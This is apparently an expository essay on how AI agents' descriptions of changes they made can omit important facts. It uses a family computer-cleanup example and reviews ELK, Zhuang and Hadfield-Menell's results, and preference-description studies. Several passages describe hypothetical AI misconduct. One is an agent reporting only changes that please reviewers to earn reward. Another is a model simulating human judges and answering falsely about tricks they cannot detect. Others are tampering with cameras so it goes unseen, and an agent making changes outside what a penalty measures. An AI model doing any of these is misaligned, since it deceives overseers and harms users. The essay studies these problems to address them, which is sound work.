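Armstrong (2017) proposes in *Understanding the important facts* that a person understands the important facts about a world if no short statement that improves their understanding would radically change their assessment of it. He imagines an AI that gets a world approved and only then mentions that it forgot to describe the brain slugs influencing everyone there. For the family, "the only copy of the holiday videos is gone" is a statement that would radically change their assessment, since it takes their valuation from +5 to −5.

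A true statement can also alarm people for no good reason, so Armstrong suggests an amendment under which the change of mind doesn't count against the person's understanding if further accurate statements would undo it. For example, the brain slugs might turn out to be a popular kind of hat in which people store backup memories.

The amendment has a gap because a comforting truth can also undo a justified change of mind. If "there is now room for ten years of new videos" cheers the family up, then under the amendment they count as having understood the important facts all along. The word "short" is also a problem because some differences take a long time to explain. And the definition only helps a tester if somebody thinks of the relevant statement.

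### Conditions nobody thinks to mention

The family's computer has always required a password when it wakes. Nobody in the family would name this as something they want, because they take it for granted. If the cleanup removed the password, the message might omit this, a parent listing differences might not check for it, and an examiner might not write a question about it. But the whole family would see the problem as soon as someone pointed it out.

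Their past choices wouldn't reveal it either. Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences that a set of comparisons can measure from those that people express in it. If the two chatbot answers in every comparison are either both secular or both traditional, the choices don't show which kind people prefer. Likewise, if every computer the family has used asked for a password, we can't tell from their choices whether they care about passwords.

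Two of the datasets in that study show how the options people are given limit what their choices can reveal. Both datasets used the same wording to ask people to start conversations about values. In PRISM, the answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the question. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, and they differed in content, such as whether they discussed the environment. A tester who uses past choices to decide what a description should mention will leave out whatever the past options had in common.

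### Differences without familiar words

Other differences are hard to express at all. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting honest answers from a model that has information its questioners can't check. In early 2022, ARC's announcement *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered up to $50,000 for ideas on this problem.

ARC imagines two Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. One is inside a model that predicts how a video will continue. The other contains everything a human understands about the world, including whatever AI assistants can teach them within a limited computing budget. Some features of reality appear only in the model's network. ARC calls this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things and categories someone uses to think about the world. It expects that the human could eventually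 understand the missing features, but not within the budget.

Training the model to answer questions might produce a direct translator, which looks up the answer in its own network and converts it into human terms, or what ARC calls a human simulator, which works out what a human would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. The two give the same answers wherever humans judge correctly, so rewarding answers that humans approve of doesn't favour the translator.

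A model trained on reviewers' approval to describe state differences could learn to report the differences a reviewer would find and no others. Anyone who checked its message against the two states would consider it accurate and complete, because it would match their own list.

Planted differences are of limited help, because a tester who plants omissions in messages can only plant those they can think of. A reader's summary below ARC's post describes a similar limit in training an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. One proposal is to have a person run the vault during training, try to fool the others, and then truthfully label what happened. The objection is that the model could learn to simulate someone cleverer than that person. It would then answer truthfully about every trick the person could devise and falsely about the rest.

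Rewarding simplicity may also backfire. If the model represents the world as subatomic particles, finding the ones that make up the diamond could take more computation than predicting what a viewer will believe.

ARC deliberately looks for worst cases, which it says may or may not arise in practice. Every training strategy it had considered at the time failed in some imaginable case. It suspected that better data wouldn't be enough and that training would have to take account of the model's internal structure as well as its answers. The worry is probably slight for a home computer, because people designed and named its settings. It is more plausible for states that nobody designed, such as an ecosystem or a market.

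### Changes that the observations do not show

Suppose the family's backups go to an online account, and the agent changed a setting there so that the provider deletes each backup after a week. A program that compares two copies of the disk misses this change because the setting isn't on the disk. Once someone thinks of the account, they can add it to the comparison.

In some of ARC's cases, tampering may be impossible to expose through any further action. The model correctly predicts that a sequence of actions will interfere with the camera, but nothing looks suspicious to the human. For example, someone could have disconnected the camera and the controls from the world and connected them to a convincing simulation.

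The record o(w) contains every observation that anyone can make in state w. If o(w) = o(w′), then any test that relies only on observations gives the same result for w and w′, even with better questions or more checkers. This is true even if one state is wonderful and the other terrible.

ARC also supposes that the undetectable tampering doesn't resemble the detectable kind in any way a human could recognise. We would then have no reason to expect a detector trained on the cases people caught to work on the ones they missed. A milder form of this problem affects any critic trained on known omissions. In ARC's cases, the information about the tampering exists only inside the model.

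### Disagreement about what matters

The parents miss the videos, while their teenage son is glad to have the space but upset that the cleanup deleted his saved games. A message that mentions the videos and backups might serve the parents well, but it wouldn't serve their son well.

Movva and colleagues measured such disagreements. In the Community Alignment dataset, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers an answer's win rate by 48%, but the researchers estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs. Preferences also reverse between datasets. Flippant jokes help an answer win on Reddit and on the chatbot-comparison site LMArena, but count against it in HH-RLHF, a dataset of ratings for training assistants.

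Averaging readers' values can hide a difference that everyone cares about. If half the readers value a change at +4 and the other half at −4, the average is zero, and a tester who ranks changes by average value will leave it out. It is safer to rank them by average absolute value, which is 4 here, or to write separate descriptions for the two groups.

### Choosing by how pleasing the description is

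None of these causes requires anyone to gain from the omission. Matters get worse when a pleasing description earns the agent a reward.

The five real changes on the family's computer are worth +3, +1, +1, −10 and −5. If a message has room for three of them, there are ten possible messages. Nine have totals below zero and would lead the family to undo the cleanup, which is the right choice. The average total is −6. Only the message with the three gains, which total +5, would lead the family to keep the cleanup. An agent that picked three changes at random would send that message one time in ten, while an agent that had learned from the family's reactions would send it every time.

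Selection can do damage even when the agent has no choice about what to report. Suppose it tries many cleanups, always reports only the amount of free space, and keeps the cleanup that leaves the most. Videos, backups and spare copies all take up space, so that cleanup is likely to be one that deleted them. If free space were unrelated to the unreported changes, selecting for it would not make those changes worse on average.

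#### The result of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this sort of selection must end badly. Their paper is about the goals people give to AI systems, but a description that decides which state people choose plays the same part. The model has these assumptions:

1. A state consists of L attributes, and the person's value U rises with each of them.
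2. The attributes compete for limited resources. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute.
3. Each attribute i has a lowest possible level, b_i.
4. The goal mentions fewer than L attributes and rises with each one it mentions.
5. A robot keeps changing the state until the goal is as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if the state settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest level. The proof is short. If an unmentioned attribute were above its lowest level, the robot could score higher by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, so the state would not have been the best one for the goal.

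Suppose a 100-gigabyte disk holds x gigabytes of free space and y gigabytes of family files, and the agent reports only x. The disk's value is √x + √y, so each extra gigabyte of either is worth less than the one before.

| Free space x | Family files y | Reported figure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 75 | 25 | 75 | 13.7 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

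Moving from (50, 50) to (100, 0) doubles the reported figure and lowers the value from 14.1 to 10. The states (100, 0) and (0, 100) are equally bad, and every other state with x + y = 100 is better.

The second theorem is stronger and gives conditions under which any incomplete goal eventually makes the person worse off by as much as one likes. The set of possible states with a value of at least u has to be compact for every u. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. Some unmentioned attribute must also have a low enough minimum. The disk doesn't meet this last condition, because y can't fall below zero and the value can't fall below 10.

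Some quantities, such as a bank balance, can go below zero. Suppose two such quantities, x and y, always sum to 10, the value of a state is −2^(−x) − 2^(−y), and the description reports only x. As x rises from 5 to 20, the value falls from about −0.06 at (5, 5) to about −8 at (13, −3) and about −1,024 at (20, −10).

#### Objections to the assumptions

These results depend largely on competition between attributes. If removing a faulty program both frees space and makes the disk last longer, selecting for free space also helps the disk. Some real attributes compete, some improve together, and some, such as the desktop picture, compete with nothing.

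Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that having unmentioned attributes at their minimum isn't always bad. If the disk's value were 2x + y, going from (50, 50) to (100, 0) would raise it from 150 to 200. Losses come from diminishing returns or from further increases using more resources. The paper captures both with sensitivity, the value a small increase in an attribute adds per unit of resources used. The second theorem's compactness condition holds if U and C are sums of separate terms, every sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, and the resources needed per unit of increase in any attribute never get close to zero.

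Real agents also stop at some point, and they may stop before they do net harm. Starting from (10, 90), the agent can raise x as far as 90 before the family is worse off than at the start. In the paper's example, a website recommends content for ad revenue and quality of engagement while ignoring diversity and community well-being. Overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls. A family that picks from three cleanups puts far less pressure on the unreported attributes than an agent that tries a million.

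The result also assumes that the goal never changes, but a person can revise it or ask for a different description. Revision alone isn't enough if the robot may destroy a great deal for a tiny gain. In that case, the person can guarantee nothing better than the outcome of switching it off immediately. If the robot is efficient, meaning that it gives something up only to gain something the goal mentions, then mentioning the attributes with the highest sensitivities guarantees an improvement as long as the state stays close to where it started. At (10, 90), another gigabyte of free space is worth three times as much as another gigabyte of files, so the agent should report free space. Near (50, 50), the two are worth the same and the guarantee no longer holds.

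This is encouraging, but it requires people to know how much each attribute matters to them, including the unmentioned ones, and a family that has never thought about backups doesn't know how much backups matter to them.

### Counting choice reversals

The most direct way to measure the problem is to test whether full information changes people's choices. A reader chooses between two states using only the description, then chooses again after examining either both states in full or a complete list of the differences. A reversal occurs when the second choice differs from the first.

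People also change their minds for no reason, so the test needs a control group that reads the same description twice. Suppose 34 of 200 readers reverse their choice after seeing the full states, and 16 of 200 do so after rereading the description. The missing information then accounts for reversals by about 9% of readers. Some readers will stick to their first choice to stay consistent, which hides reversals. To avoid this, the tester can give the description to some people and the full states to others, and compare how many in each group choose the new state. That comparison shows only the net effect, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out.

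Reversals also differ in how much loss they cause. For the family, keeping the cleanup instead of undoing it is a loss of 10. A hundred reversals between states that differ by 0.1 add up to the same loss, so the tester should record the loss as well as the number of reversals.

The test states have to be selected the same way as the states compared in practice. In the disk example, choosing the state with the higher figure is always right when both states have x below 50 and always wrong when both have x above 50. A test on ordinary cleanups could therefore find no reversals, while an agent that searched for the highest figure would produce almost only reversals.

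The full states are also an imperfect standard, because people overlook changes even when they can see both states. A reader who doesn't reverse their judgment after seeing the full states may have missed the same difference twice.

Asking readers whether they like a description is not enough to check it. Wojtowicz and colleagues had people choose between films and showed them statements about what each choice suggested, such as a liking for emotional depth. One group could accept or remove each statement. They clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that used this feedback, but the feedback did not improve predictions of their choices (an estimated change of −0.7 percentage points).

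### Predicting preferences from descriptions

Researchers have more often run a related test, measuring how well the described differences between two items predict which one people prefer. Ideally, they compare this with how well the full items predict the same preference. The studies below cover chatbot answers, summaries, captions, films and moral dilemmas, not states of the world.

In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o read pairs of answers and propose ways in which two models differ, such as formal versus friendly. Two other models judged which answer in each pair ranked higher on each scale. The researchers used these judgements to make two predictions on held-out pairs.

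| Items compared | Identifies the model | Predicts the preferred item | Source of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 80% | 61% | People |
| News summaries | 71% | 61% | AI judges |
| Solutions to maths problems | 97% | 73% | AI judges |
| Image captions | 99% | 89% | AI judges |

For the chatbot answers, the discovered descriptions identified the model more often than a ready-made list of ten common differences, which was right 72% of the time. But they predicted people's preferences no better than the list, which was right 61% of the time. One reason may be that the system looks for new differences in the pairs where it misidentified the model, not in those where it mispredicted the preference.

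The maths and news results suggest that the descriptions left out something that influenced the AI judges. The judges preferred GPT-4o's solution in 76% of the maths comparisons and one model's summary in 71% of the news comparisons. If the held-out pairs had the same mix, always choosing the more popular model would have predicted the judges' preferences better than the descriptions did.

In one known case, a system built by Dunlap and colleagues missed that ChatGPT may make up facts, a difference that would change how most readers choose between ChatGPT's answers and human ones. People in an earlier project had compared the same answers and recorded ten insights. The system found most of them, including that ChatGPT is more formal and gives longer answers. The researchers attribute the omission to the model that proposed the differences, since making up facts is a weakness of GPT models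 themselves.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) tries to compress a set of human preferences into a few principles, such as "select the more polite output". A model proposes principles for each comparison, the system merges similar ones and tests them, and the best go into a list. Another model then tries to reproduce the original choices using the list.

A model can already predict fairly well what people like, so its agreement with them is weak evidence about the list. The researchers therefore also reversed every human choice. On 324 held-out comparisons, a model without a list agreed with the reversed choices 34% of the time, and a model with a list derived from other reversed choices agreed 61% of the time, so the list evidently conveyed something. A model that ignored the list and reversed its own answers would have scored about 66%.

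The researchers call the compression "lossy", and their procedure drops two kinds of principle that matter here. By default, it discards any principle relevant to fewer than 10% of comparisons, so it would omit a loss that affects one family in twenty. It also ranks principles by correct predictions minus incorrect ones, so a principle on which people split evenly scores zero.

Movva and colleagues did make the comparison with full items, and their descriptions improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as a neural network did. They also found more than one and a half times as many significant preferences as the method of Findeis and colleagues. Unlike the older method, theirs found that LMArena users tend to vote against answers that refuse a request, even when the other answer is harmful.

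A feature can predict choices without reflecting what people value. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34% less often, although most of the people choosing were politically centrist or left-leaning. Judging from the examples, Movva and colleagues think sustainability wasn't relevant to the questions. A describer that treated the result as a measure of what people value might leave out environmental damage, or even present it as an advantage.

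There is also evidence that short descriptions can capture much of what matters. Wojtowicz and colleagues had about 900 people each make 20 choices, either between moral options or between films. Predictions based on ten named dimensions were 7 to 8 percentage points more accurate than those based on ten random ones. They were also at least as accurate as predictions based on the ten dimensions that cover the most variation, even though the named dimensions covered only about 15% of the variation.

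But predictive accuracy is an average over ordinary choices. If backups decide the choice in one comparison out of 50, a description that omits them lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points. The whole item in these studies also fits on a screen, with no hidden online account or tampered camera.

### Asking people what matters

As one remedy, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, propose asking people which features matter to them as well as which of two options they prefer. If a mushroom forager mentions only colour and shape, the method infers that weight doesn't matter, swaps the two mushrooms' weights, and adds the new pair to its training data with the same mushroom preferred. In tests on choosing mushrooms and booking flights, it learned preferences from fewer comparisons than a method that used choices alone. In a study with people, which covered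 only the mushrooms, the extra questions didn't significantly increase their effort.

That inference is risky when people haven't noticed a difference. Suppose the family compares two cleaned computers, one with backups on and one with backups off, and says it prefers the second for its free space. The method would swap the backup settings and record that the preference stays the same, so the family's oversight would count as evidence that backups are unimportant. Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by swapping only the values that appear in the pair, so the backup setting isn't changed if both computers have backups on.

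They also ask people to compare individual features directly, which is the more useful half of the method here. A tester with a list of changes can ask, "Backups are off on one of these computers. Does that matter to you?" If there are thousands of changes, someone still has to decide which ones to ask about.

When there is no list, a model can ask people open-ended questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), a model interviewed people for up to five minutes and then predicted their decisions. It predicted which of 16 articles they would like and whether they would find it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread in 28 situations. A third task concerned rules for valid email addresses. Predictions based on open-ended questions were better than those based on people's own written instructions in the article and email tasks, and about as good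 in the bread task.

People also told Li and colleagues that the interview raised considerations they hadn't anticipated, which makes it a promising way to uncover conditions that people take for granted. Before a cleanup, a model could ask the family what they would be most upset to lose, or what should still work afterwards without anyone having to think about it. Asking beforehand also keeps the agent's message from shaping the answers.

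An interview can't cover differences that neither side has words for or that the interviewer doesn't think to ask about. Interviews work better when family members disagree, because a model can interview each member separately and give each one a different description.

### Penalising side effects

As a remaining remedy, a developer can subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for every large change outside its task, as in the research on baselines, whether or not a description mentions the change. The penalty then applies even to changes that nobody thought of or that nobody can explain.

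Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show why this would work in the ideal case. If the agent keeps every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was, its goal can match the person's true value with those attributes held fixed, so any gain in the goal is a real gain. Suppose a disk has 20 gigabytes of free space, 50 of family files and 30 of junk that nobody values. If the agent may delete the junk but not the family files, it can raise free space to 50 gigabytes, which raises the value from 11.5 to 14.1. Without the junk, the agent could not free any space, so the penalty would prevent the task along with the harm.

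The paper also combines the two ideas. At each step, the person mentions only the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivities, and the robot holds everything else constant. If value has diminishing returns and costs don't fall as attributes grow, the state converges to the best possible one. The person must know their own sensitivities, and the robot must be able to avoid affecting a large, unknown set of attributes. The paper predicts that the second requirement will remain difficult to meet.

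Practical penalties are instead based on the overall size of a change. As in the reconstruction test, changing the backup setting makes very little difference in bytes, so a strong penalty would discourage the cleanup without protecting the backups. It would also discourage welcome surprises, such as rescuing files from a failing part of the disk.

An agent that tries many cleanups and keeps the one with the best score after the penalty will favour changes that the penalty underestimates. The developer can give more weight to backups, passwords and irreplaceable files, but only after someone has thought of them. If the measure covers only the disk, the agent can change the setting in the online backup account without any penalty.
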